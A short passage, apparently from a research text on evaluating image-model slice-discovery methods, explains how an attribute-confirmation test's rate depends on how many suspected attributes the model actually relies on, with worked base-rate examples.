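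A better estimate would come from taking a random sample of the slices that one method returns, writing down the suspected attribute for each, and testing them all with image edits, a placebo edit and a fixed threshold. The confirmation rate would still depend on the dataset. Suppose the test confirms 90% of the attributes that a model relies on and wrongly confirms 10% of the others. If the model relies on 60% of the suspected attributes, as it might in a dataset with many strong correlations, the test will confirm 58% of them. If most of the slices are just rare or mislabelled images and the model relies on only 20% of the suspected attributes, the same test will confirm 26%.
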